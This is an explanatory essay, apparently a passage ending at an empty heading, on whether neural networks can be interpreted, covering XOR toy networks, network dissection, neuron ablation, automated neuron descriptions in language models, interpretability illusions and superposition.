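# Can deep neural networks be interpreted? Neuron meaning, overparametrisation and sensitivity analysis

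## What there is to interpret in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many small, similar calculations. The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or the air temperature at points around the globe. The outputs might be a guess at what the photograph shows, or a weather forecast. The function also contains numbers of its own, billions of them in large networks. An automatic procedure adjusts these until the outputs match a collection of examples, so nobody writes the rule that connects inputs to outputs.

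All of a network's inner numbers can be inspected, but people can seldom say what any of them stands for. Interpretability researchers try to change that. Some examine the network's parts to see whether they have a meaning that people could state. Others study how the output changes when the inputs change, without looking inside the network. Researchers disagree about how far either approach can go, partly because they use "meaning" for different things.

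### Neurons, weights and layers

The basic element is the neuron, which owes its name to a loose analogy with brain cells. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight for that input. It adds up the products, adds one further number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function, the activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. With inputs x1 to xn, weights w1 to wn, bias b and activation function f, the calculation is

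z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b, and then activation = f(z).

The lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* give the example of a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the weighted sum plus the bias is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. Applying the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, gives an activation of 0.70. A simpler and very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero (ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)). With ReLU, the same neuron would have an activation of 0.87. If the bias were −0.5, the total would be −0.13 and the activation 0. A ReLU neuron is inactive until its weighted sum passes a threshold, after which its activation rises linearly with the sum.

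Neurons come in layers. All the neurons of a layer take the same inputs, and their activations are the inputs of the next layer. If W is a table with one row of weights per neuron and b a list with one bias per neuron, the whole layer computes

h = f(Wx + b),

where f acts on each entry separately. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and a deep network has several of them. The activation function matters more than its simplicity suggests. Without it, each layer would take weighted sums of weighted sums, which are again just weighted sums, and a hundred layers could do no more than one.

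Training sets a network's weights and biases, which start at random values. Verleysen (2002), in *The Explanatory Power of Artificial Neural Networks*, describes this as a loop. A program feeds the network the inputs of one example, compares the output with the right answer, and uses the difference to adjust the weights slightly so that the next output is closer. It repeats this for every example, usually several times. No step specifies a purpose for any particular weight. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

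### Two networks for one task

A task small enough to do by hand shows most of the difficulties. There are two inputs, each off (0) or on (1), and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is on. Logicians call this exclusive or, XOR for short. A single weighted sum cannot do it. To give 0 when both inputs are off, its bias must be 0; to give 1 for each input alone, both weights must be 1; and then it gives 2 when both are on. One hidden layer of two ReLU neurons is enough, and there is more than one way to set it up:

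Network A: output = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Network B: output = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Network A has the same hidden layer as a textbook solution by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, which Cinar and Gaussier (2020) reproduce in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*. The table gives every activation for the four on/off cases.

| x1 | x2 | A: ReLU(x1+x2) | A: ReLU(x1+x2−1) | A: output | B: ReLU(x1−x2) | B: ReLU(x2−x1) | B: output |
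|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks give the correct output for every input. In A, one neuron's activation is the number of inputs that are on, and the other neuron is active only when both are on. The output is that number, minus 2 when both inputs are on. In B, one neuron is active only when the first input is on and the second is off, and the other only when the second is on and the first is off. The output is the sum of their activations. Both descriptions are accurate, but no neuron in A computes the same function as any neuron in B.

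Networks A and B give different outputs when both inputs are strictly between 0 and 1. On the square of inputs from 0 to 1, the outputs differ by exactly twice the distance to the nearest edge. The difference is largest in the middle, where both inputs are 0.5 and A gives 1 while B gives 0. The networks agree along the edges, including at the corners, where the four examples lie, so training on those examples alone gives no reason to prefer A, B or a mixture of the two.

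### Why a weight is unlike a spring constant

Models in physics also have adjustable numbers. Hooke's law gives the force of a spring as F = kx, where x is the stretch and k the stiffness in newtons per metre. We can work out k by hanging a known mass on the spring and measuring the stretch. The same k then predicts the result of a separate experiment, which measures how fast the mass bounces. So k describes a property of the spring, and people who measure it carefully get the same value.

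Verleysen illustrates the other kind of model with tides. One can derive them from gravity and the positions of the sun and moon, or record the tide at one spot every day for ten years and fit a network to the record. Either model may satisfy a fisherman who wants to know the time of high water. But in Verleysen's account, the network models observations rather than reality, and it need not contain a number that represents the moon's mass.

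Training sets the weights of such a network only through their joint effect on the output. In network A, for example, we can double the incoming weights and bias of the neuron that the −2 multiplies, then replace the −2 with −1. The output stays the same for every input, so no measurement outside the network could show whether −2 or −1 was correct.

This contrast has exceptions on both sides. Weights can be hard to interpret even in a linear model, which is a single weighted sum with one weight per input. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. And a network sometimes contains a physical quantity. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, discusses work from 2023 in which Lemos and colleagues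 trained a network on the observed orbits of the planets. They then searched for a short formula that would reproduce some of the network's inner values, and found Newton's law of gravitation. Certain variables inside the network very closely matched the gravitational forces.

Beisbart describes this result as "explanation in, explanation out". The researchers had built the network as a graph whose links represented forces between pairs of bodies, and they had built in Newton's second and third laws. The network still had to find the values of the forces, which was hard with so many bodies pulling on one another. The result does not show that an ordinary network, with none of this built in, would also find forces.

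### Three questions about a trained network

An explanation of a network can cover what its parts represent (meaning), how they together produce the output (mechanism), or how the output depends on the inputs (dependence). Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. In network A, a certain neuron stands for "both inputs are on", and the network computes its output by subtracting twice that neuron's activation from the count of inputs that are on. Turning x1 on raises the output when x2 is off and lowers it when x2 is on. Network B has the same dependence, but the statements about meaning and mechanism are false for it.

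Research has tended to specialise. Sharkey and colleagues describe one line of work in which researchers asked why a model made a particular decision, and developed methods for attributing an output to its inputs. In a later line, mechanistic interpretability, researchers study a network's internal parts to find out how it solves a whole class of problems.

Brigo (2019), in *Deep Learning*, tests whether each layer of a network visibly picks out more abstract properties than the one before, as people had hoped. The test case is a standard teaching example, a small network that recognises handwritten digits from 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. A plot of the first layer's weights shows nothing of the kind. Brigo says those weights might still be read as a relation from each input to many neurons, but after the first layer the relations become a "messy many to many". This is a crude test on one old-fashioned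 network. Researchers have since studied individual neurons in much larger networks with better tools. Sharkey and colleagues conclude from that work that networks do not naturally divide into neurons or layers, partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated.

### What an assigned meaning has to do

One might require at least three things before agreeing that a neuron means "both inputs are on". The weakest requirement is selectivity, which means that the neuron is active when the property is present and inactive when it is absent. A stricter standard also requires that the rest of the network use the activation to produce the output, since a neuron can track a property on which nothing later depends. The strictest requirement is stability, which means that a part with the same meaning should appear again if one retrains the same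 kind of network on the same task from different random weights.

The neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) in network A meets the selectivity requirement, at least for on/off inputs, because it is active only in the last row of the table. It meets the use requirement because the output in that row would be 2 without it. It fails the stability requirement if a second round of training produces network B. Two people may agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the label "both are on" means anything, because the one who accepts the label is thinking of selectivity and use in this network, while the other is thinking of stability. People with a background in physics may expect stability because a spring constant stays the same when remeasured. Stability may hardly matter to an engineer who has one faulty network to repair.

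Much work on the insides of neural networks tries to determine what activates a part of the network and what effect that activation has downstream. Sharkey and colleagues recommend describing a part by both, and they treat any such description as a hypothesis until someone has tested it.

Even within one network, the meaning may not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR. They then searched it exhaustively for circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits and, for each one, listed the consistent ways of reading its neurons as logic gates such as "and" and "or". Reading a neuron as a gate requires choosing which activations count as "on", and more than one choice is often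 possible. Circuits had about 536 readings each on average. When the experiment was repeated with hidden layers of two to five neurons, no network had exactly one reading, and the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew.

The 85 circuits each work by themselves, but the full network may not rely on them, so counting only those it uses might remove many. The number of readings also fell when the team trained a network on up to four logic tasks at once, and real networks perform far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. One could accept an explanation that lets people predict and steer the network, even if others would work as well. I don't think someone who wants to say what a neuron really means can do the same, because incompatible readings cannot all be the real one.

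### Transparency, explanation after the fact, and understanding

Lipton drew a distinction that the field still uses. Transparency concerns how a model works. Post-hoc explanation, or explanation after the fact, offers useful information about a model's outputs without necessarily revealing how it arrived at them. Lipton divides transparency further:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time.
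- Decomposability: each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure itself, for instance because they can prove that it always reaches one solution.

Networks A and B are easy to simulate, with nine weights and biases each, and their neurons have plain descriptions when the inputs are on/off. But they lack a unique solution, since two quite different settings fit the examples perfectly. For a linear model, one can often prove that there is only one solution. Lipton argues that this does not make linear models more interpretable in every sense, because one with thousands of elaborately constructed inputs can be harder to follow than a compact network. Anyone who calls a model interpretable should therefore say in which sense. The advice still applies a decade later. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*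 (2026) calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept" and sorts its models by the same three kinds of transparency.

Explaining a model after the fact doesn't require replacing it with a less accurate one, but the explanation can be plausible and wrong. In Lipton's example, one model chooses actions in a game and another, trained on explanations from human players, describes the strategy in words. The description may sound like a good player's reasons without matching how the first model chose its actions.

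Beisbart also asks what it would take for a network to help people understand the world. A scientist might train a network that correctly predicts a thunderstorm. To understand why the storm happened, on Beisbart's account, the scientist must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct, accept it with good reason, and be able to reason with it, for example about what would have happened under slightly different conditions. The explanation must contain something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, or bring many different phenomena under one scheme.

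At face value, the network provides a less complete explanation. The temperatures and pressures had certain values, the atmosphere behaves as the network's function describes, and therefore a storm occurred. The second of these steps is not a known law and identifies no cause. A conventional weather simulation differs because its programmers put in the Navier–Stokes equations, the laws of fluid motion, which also explain many things besides weather. A network might have such laws somewhere in its weights, but running it successfully does not show that it does. Someone has to find them and show that the network uses them to make its predictions. Even then, the explanation might involve too many parameters for anyone to reason with.

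One could object that a network that succeeded over an enormous range of cases would almost have to track the real laws. Beisbart does not object to this in principle, but considers present networks too narrow for the argument to work. Weather networks are narrow in this way, but it is less obvious that general-purpose language models are. Sharkey and colleagues set a more practical standard, which concerns the network rather than the weather. For them, understanding a network means knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal with it.

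A model can sometimes support a scientific claim without anyone interpreting its parts. Beisbart describes a climate study by Knüsel and Baumberger, who used a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. They ran it with and without the human contribution to the atmosphere's energy balance, and only the run with that contribution reproduced the observed warming. This supports the claim that human activity is a partial cause of the warming, provided that the model has the relevant correlations right and the changed input is not a proxy for some other cause missing from the data.

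## What it takes for a neuron to stand for something

Networks A and B have only four on/off inputs, so a short table can show everything their neurons do. A network that recognises photographs has far too many possible inputs for that. To claim that one of its neurons stands for trees, researchers have to measure, on a sample of images, how well the neuron's activation matches the presence of trees. A good match establishes selectivity, but to establish use they also have to interfere with the neuron and see what happens to the output.

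### Matching neurons to concepts

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the process of matching neurons to concepts for convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition. A neuron in a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of the image, so instead of a single number it produces a map of activations, which shows where in the image it responds.

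Bau and colleagues compared these maps with images in which people had already marked what was where. They merged several image collections into one, with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each neuron, their program takes five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the level that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
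3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the region above that level.
4. For each concept, compute how far the marked regions overlap with the regions that people labelled.
5. Give the neuron the label of the best-matching concept, provided that the overlap score is above 0.04.

The overlap score is the intersection over union, or IoU. If M is the set of pixels marked for the neuron and L the set labelled with the concept, counted over all the images, then

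IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M, L or both).

A score of 1 would mean that the two regions coincide exactly. The threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. It is still well above chance, because a neuron that responded at random positions would score about 0.003 for a concept that covers 1% of all pixels. The procedure also limits the scores of neurons that respond to common things. If sky covered 20% of all pixels, even a neuron that responded only to sky could score at most 0.5/20 = 0.025, and would get no label. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of labelled neurons but not the ranking of networks.

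In many layers, most neurons get no label. MIT CSAIL's online report on one layer, *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, labels 99 of the 256 neurons ("units"), or 39%. Several neurons can share a concept. At least six are labelled for trees, and none of them scores above 0.06. A neuron for cars scores much higher, at 0.19.

People can describe more neurons than the program can. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, human raters agreed on an interpretation for 194 of 256 neurons. For those neurons, they accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the program's poor result there to their list of concepts, which had too few colours and textures. A neuron that responds to something missing from the list gets a low score, however selective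 it is.

A neuron with a low score can also be a good detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues dissected a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "runway" and "ski resort". The 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Neuron 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, but it could tell airplanes from other objects in a separate collection of photographs with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody had labelled airplanes in the training images, and not every picture of a runway or hangar contains an airplane.

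The 2017 team tested whether, with more than a thousand concepts to choose from, almost any combination of neurons would match one. They replaced the 256 activations of an AlexNet layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixing was a rotation, which loses no information, so the next layer could undo it and produce exactly the same output. The number of distinct concepts with a match fell by 80%. Bau told Hardesty (2017), in *Peering into neural networks*, that the result hinted at something close to a "grandmother neuron", the neuroscientists' name for a brain cell that responds to one particular person.

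The experiment also shows that a network can work about as well without such neurons. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the upper layers of a network on mixed activations and reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the mixing. Similarly, batch normalisation, a routine technique that rescales each layer's activations during training, slightly raised one network's accuracy while significantly reducing the number of concepts its neurons matched.

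The evidence that neurons' concepts are stable is weaker. Zhou and colleagues trained the same network three more times from different random weights. About as many neurons matched a concept each time, but that doesn't establish that they matched the same concepts. When they took a network trained to recognise objects and trained it further on scenes, only 139 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer kept their label, and a neuron that had responded to white dogs ended up responding to waterfalls.

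### Removing neurons and watching the output

Ablation tests whether a network uses a neuron, usually by setting the neuron's activation to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. In network A, ablating the neuron for "both inputs are on" makes one of the four answers wrong, while ablating the counting neuron makes three wrong.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether selective neurons matter more to a network than others. They measured selectivity for the classes that the network was learning to tell apart, using an index from neuroscience:

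selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest).

Here μmax is the neuron's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μrest is its mean activation for all other classes. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it is active for only one class.

The team then ablated neurons and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer network for small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so selective neurons tended to matter less, though nearly all of the effect came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network, ablating selective neurons did no more damage than ablating others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that focus on highly selective neurons may be misleading.

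Network A shows how this can happen. Suppose the two classes are "exactly one input is on" and "none or both are on". The counting neuron has a mean activation of 1 for both classes, so its selectivity is 0. The "both are on" neuron has means of 0 and 0.5, so its selectivity is 1. But the network gets three answers wrong without the counting neuron and one wrong without the other. The calculation needs the count, but the network has to combine it with something else to separate the classes.

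The result has two limitations. Morcos and colleagues point out that they tested selectivity for classes, not for features such as snow or wheels. They also measured damage to the network as a whole, which may be small even when a neuron matters a great deal to a few classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), by a group that included Zhou and Bau, looked at each class separately. It confirmed that a neuron's class selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but found it a good guide to its importance for individual classes.

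The difference can be large, as in the scene network that Bau and colleagues dissected in 2020. They ablated each of the 512 neurons in turn and ranked them by how much this reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes. The top four neurons matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered the accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, put the loss from the snow neuron alone at 9–10%. The table gives the results for larger groups.

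| Neurons removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | Which of 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 neurons left the network barely able to recognise ski resorts but lowered its overall accuracy by less than a percentage point. The same pattern held for the other scenes. Removing the 20 neurons that mattered most to a scene reduced accuracy for that scene to 53.0% on average.

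These results fit with those of Morcos and colleagues better than they may seem to, because a neuron can be highly selective for a concept without being very selective for any one class. A snow neuron is an example, since snow appears in several kinds of scene. Bau and colleagues found that the neurons with the clearest labels tended to matter for many classes.

The ski-resort experiment supports the labels only indirectly, because the team chose the neurons by the damage they caused and looked at the labels afterwards. Snow and mountains fit a ski resort well, but houses and trees would fit many other scenes too. A stricter test is to choose neurons by their label and then check for the effect you would expect from that label. Bau and colleagues did this in a generative network that turns random numbers into realistic images of churches. When they removed the 20 neurons that overlapped most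 with trees, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in walls and windows where the trees had been.

Nearly half of the tree area survived, so other neurons must also contribute to trees. Turning neurons on had less predictable effects. Activating 20 "door" neurons at a chosen spot often produced a door in a suitable style if the spot was on a building, but almost never if it was in the sky or on a tree. The neurons help to produce doors, but whether a door appears also depends on activity in the rest of the network.

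### Describing neurons in words

A fixed list of concepts is a serious limitation when interpreting language models, whose neurons might respond to anything from a grammatical form to a topic. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI instead used GPT-4 to write free-form descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model.

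GPT-4 first reads passages of text and the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short description of what activates the neuron. Given only this description and new text, GPT-4 then predicts the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A score of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship.

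Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) put the average score at 0.151 in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. At that correlation, the predictions account for only about 2% of the variance in the activations. OpenAI said in its announcement that GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's. Scores rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and then revised its description. The company published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 anyway, for others to improve on.

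Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce improved on the method a year later and described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. One model writes 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron, a second model scores them, and the program keeps the best. For one neuron, the candidate "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can have negative as well as positive activations, so each gets two descriptions. One neuron is strongly positive on mentions of the east coast and strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest.

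On a sample of 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that a human expert had refined about three times each. The scoring model had been trained on descriptions much like the automatic ones, which could have given them an advantage. When the team used a different scoring model without that training, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. So the automatic descriptions seem to be about as good as an expert's, but the scores depend heavily on the scoring model. It isn't clear how much of the remaining error comes from poor descriptions and how much from neurons that have no short description.

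The procedure works for any single number that a network computes from its input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines what is to be explained just as broadly, including weighted combinations of neurons such as those that sparse autoencoders (a type of auxiliary network) are trained to find.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Choi and colleagues wrote their descriptions from the texts that activated each neuron most, and scored them mainly on texts of the same kind. This shortcut is common because a neuron's strongest examples often share an obvious feature, but those examples may reveal little about the rest of its behaviour.

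The counting neuron in network A has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2. It activates most strongly when both inputs are on, so someone who looked only at that case would give it the same label as the other neuron. The label also depends on the sample, even though the neuron itself doesn't change. The counting neuron would seem to stand for "x1 is on" if x2 were off in every available example, and for "x2 is on" if x1 were always off.

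Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this problem in the language model BERT. They ran a large collection of sentences through the model, picked a neuron in its last layer, and looked at the sentences that activated it most. These sentences shared a clear pattern, but when the team used a different collection, the sentences that most activated the same neuron shared a different pattern. Someone who used only the first collection would have had a convincing label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

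Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the text collections, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. Within one collection, a property such as topic may happen to correlate with a neuron's activation, even though the two don't correlate in general. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. Researchers were still re-auditing neurons in 2026.

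Looking beyond the top examples also helps. In the experiment with random mixtures, Zhou and colleagues found a mixture for which the most strongly activating images consistently showed heads, but its overlap score over the whole dataset was lower than those images suggested. In Llama, Choi and colleagues found neurons whose descriptions mentioned the Bible but which were active on text with no biblical content. They also found that some of the model's behaviour depended on activations well below a neuron's maximum, which their descriptions may not cover.

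### What a description leaves out

Even a description that was right about every input could leave the neuron's role unexplained. The activation of a neuron depends on the weights that lead into it, while its effect depends on the weights that lead out. Network A makes the difference easy to see if the outgoing weight of the "both are on" neuron is a variable c:

output = ReLU(x1 + x2) − c·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

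With c = 2, the network computes "exactly one input is on". With c = 1, the output for the last row of the table is 1 instead of 0, so the network computes "at least one input is on". With c = 0, the neuron has no effect and the network counts the inputs that are on. In all three networks, "both are on" predicts the neuron's activation perfectly and would earn the top score.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers "the what, not the how". In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested OpenAI's descriptions on both counts. They checked whether a neuron was active on all the texts its description covered and on no others. They also treated each description as a causal claim and tested whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high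 error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts they supposedly represented.

A failed causal test undermines the claim that the model uses a neuron to represent a concept. The description of what activates the neuron may still be correct. The model may store the same information in many neurons, so that changing one makes little difference.

### Neurons that store physical quantities

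In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018), Iten and colleagues designed a network in which a physical quantity would be much easier to find than usual. They modelled it on how physicists condense observations into a few quantities and use those to answer questions.

The first half of the network takes in the observations and ends in a layer of only a few neurons. The second half receives those neurons' activations and a question, such as where a body will be at a later time, and has to answer from these alone. In one case, the observations were the positions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth. After training, the middle neurons stored the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, the quantities a Sun-centred model of the solar system uses.

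The spring from Hooke's law shows what a narrow middle layer contributes. Suppose we record 50 positions of a mass bouncing on a spring, and repeat this for many springs with the same mass and initial stretch. The network has to predict each mass's position at later times. A middle layer of 50 neurons could copy the record and leave all the processing to the second half of the network. With one neuron, the first half has to condense the record into a single number, and only the stiffness k differs from spring to spring. If the predictions are accurate, that neuron must hold a number from which the second half can work out k. The second half must also be using that number, since it has no other information about the spring.

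But the number need not be k itself. The first half computes the activation h = e(x) from the observations x, and the second half gives the answer d(h, q) to question q. Let g be any function that can be undone, such as doubling or taking the square root of a positive number. A network whose first half computes g(e(x)), and whose second half begins by undoing g, gives the same answers to every question. The middle neuron could therefore hold 2k, √k or 1/k, and we couldn't tell which by measuring the outputs. In the same way, the weights of network A could change without changing its output.

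A network that encodes more than one quantity can also mix them. If the springs differed in friction c as well as stiffness k, two middle neurons could hold k + c and k − c. Together they would contain everything the second half needs, but neither would correspond to a textbook quantity. Training can discourage such mixtures by penalising neurons that carry overlapping information, but each neuron's scale remains arbitrary.

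Physicists have some of the same freedom. They could describe a spring by its stiffness, k, or by the square root of its stiffness, h = √k. They prefer the first because it gives a simpler law, F = kx instead of F = h²x. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) discusses this connection between concepts and equations, and proposes a network that searches for both together. Requiring a simple equation could rule out many alternatives, but not all. For example, using the reciprocal of the stiffness, c = 1/k, gives F = x/c, which is about as simple as F = kx.

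Iten and colleagues also knew what to look for, since they could compare each middle neuron with quantities that physicists already use. This would not be possible for a system that nobody understands. Most networks have no such narrow layer. They have hundreds or thousands of neurons at every stage, and nothing in their design forces a single neuron to represent a whole quantity, or to represent only one.

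## Why one neuron responds to several things

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The neuron, called 4e:55, is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Language models have such neurons too. One neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

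Both neurons are polysemantic, since each responds to several things that seem unrelated. We can't tell from 4e:55's activation alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

The counting neuron in network A shows why the word "seem" matters in this definition. Suppose x1 is on when a picture contains a cat's face, and x2 is on when it contains the front of a car. Either one alone gives the neuron an activation of 1, so a list of what activates it would contain two unrelated things. But both inputs affect the neuron in the same way, and "how many of the two are present" describes its activation for all four combinations of inputs. Whether it has one meaning or two depends on whether we accept the count as a single property.

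A polysemantic neuron may respond to seemingly unrelated things because the network has too few neurons, or because of an accident at the start of training. Or the things may be related in a way that people have missed.

### Too few neurons for the features

If every neuron stood for one concept, a layer could represent only as many concepts as it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* points out that a network of 1,000 neurons could then hold at most 1,000 concepts, and that recognising dogs well already takes several, such as a dog's face.

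Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argued that networks can escape this limit. A network can represent a feature (a property of the input) by a direction, which is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons, instead of by one neuron. Superposition means storing more features than the layer has neurons by letting their directions overlap. The toy model takes in a list x with one number per feature, compresses it into a shorter list h = Wx, and tries to rebuild the original from h:

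output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The entries of h are the activations of the middle neurons, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, measures how far h points in each feature's direction. The model then adds the bias b to each result, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

With two middle neurons, we can draw the features' directions as arrows on paper. Two arrows can be at right angles, so that neither feature affects the other, but five arrows can't all be at right angles to each other. The most even arrangement puts neighbouring arrows 72 degrees apart, like the points of a regular pentagon. If all the arrows have length 1, the entries of WᵀW are the cosines of the angles between them. These are 1 for a feature with itself, 0.31 for neighbours, and −0.81 for features 144 degrees apart. The first middle neuron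 has weights of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 for the five features, so all five affect it.

The table gives the readings before the bias, and the outputs with a bias of −0.31 for every feature.

| Features on | Stage | 1 (0°) | 2 (72°) | 3 (144°) | 4 (216°) | 5 (288°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | Before bias | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 only | Output | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
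| 1 and 2 | Before bias | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | Output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | Before bias | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | Output | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is on, it adds 0.31 to the reading of each of its neighbours, and the bias cancels this. The bias also lowers feature 1's own reading to 0.69, but making the arrows about 20% longer and setting the bias to −0.45 restores it to 1. Two neurons can then represent any one of five features without error.

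The arrangement fails when features 1 and 3 are on together. Each subtracts 0.81 from the other's reading, which leaves both at 0.19. Feature 2 is off, but it lies between them, so each adds 0.31 to its reading, for a total of 0.62. After the bias, the output shows feature 2 but not feature 1 or 3.

Whether superposition is worth these errors depends on how often features occur together. The alternative is to give two features a neuron each and always guess the average value for the other three. If each feature is independently on in half of all inputs, the total squared error over the five features averages about 1.5 for the pentagon (with the longer arrows) and 0.75 for the alternative, so superposition is twice as bad. If each feature is on in only 1% of inputs, the averages are 0.0013 and 0.030, so superposition is more than 20 times better. This is because two or more features are on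 together in only 0.1% of inputs, while 3% of inputs contain at least one of the three features that the alternative has no neuron for. Most things in the world are rare in this way; few photographs contain a snail, for example, and very few contain both a snail and a train.

A larger layer can represent many more features. Two random directions in a layer of 1,000 neurons typically have a cosine of around 0.03, so many features can overlap with little leakage between any two of them.

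If superposition explains 4e:55, cats and cars share the neuron because they rarely appear in the same place, and later neurons can distinguish them by combining 4e:55 with other neurons. The pairing would mean nothing, just as the five features in the toy model can go round the pentagon in 12 orders, all equally good. This is why many researchers stopped labelling neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders, which they train to recover the underlying directions.

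### Sharing by accident

Neurons can also be polysemantic when a network has enough of them to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) traces this to the random initial weights, which connect each feature slightly more strongly to some neurons than to others. In the small networks it studied, training strengthens a feature's strongest connection until that neuron represents the feature almost alone. If two features happen to start with their strongest connections to the same neuron, both can end up on it while other neurons stay unused.

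Two features can easily land on the same neuron by chance, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. If 100 features each land on one of 1,000 neurons at random, there are 4,950 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. We should therefore expect about five pairs to share one, even with ten times as many neurons as features. Doubling the number of neurons would only halve the expected number of shared pairs.

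This explanation is compatible with superposition, since a network could have both kinds of sharing. But it means a polysemantic neuron is not evidence that the network had too few neurons to give each feature its own.

### The V-shape reading

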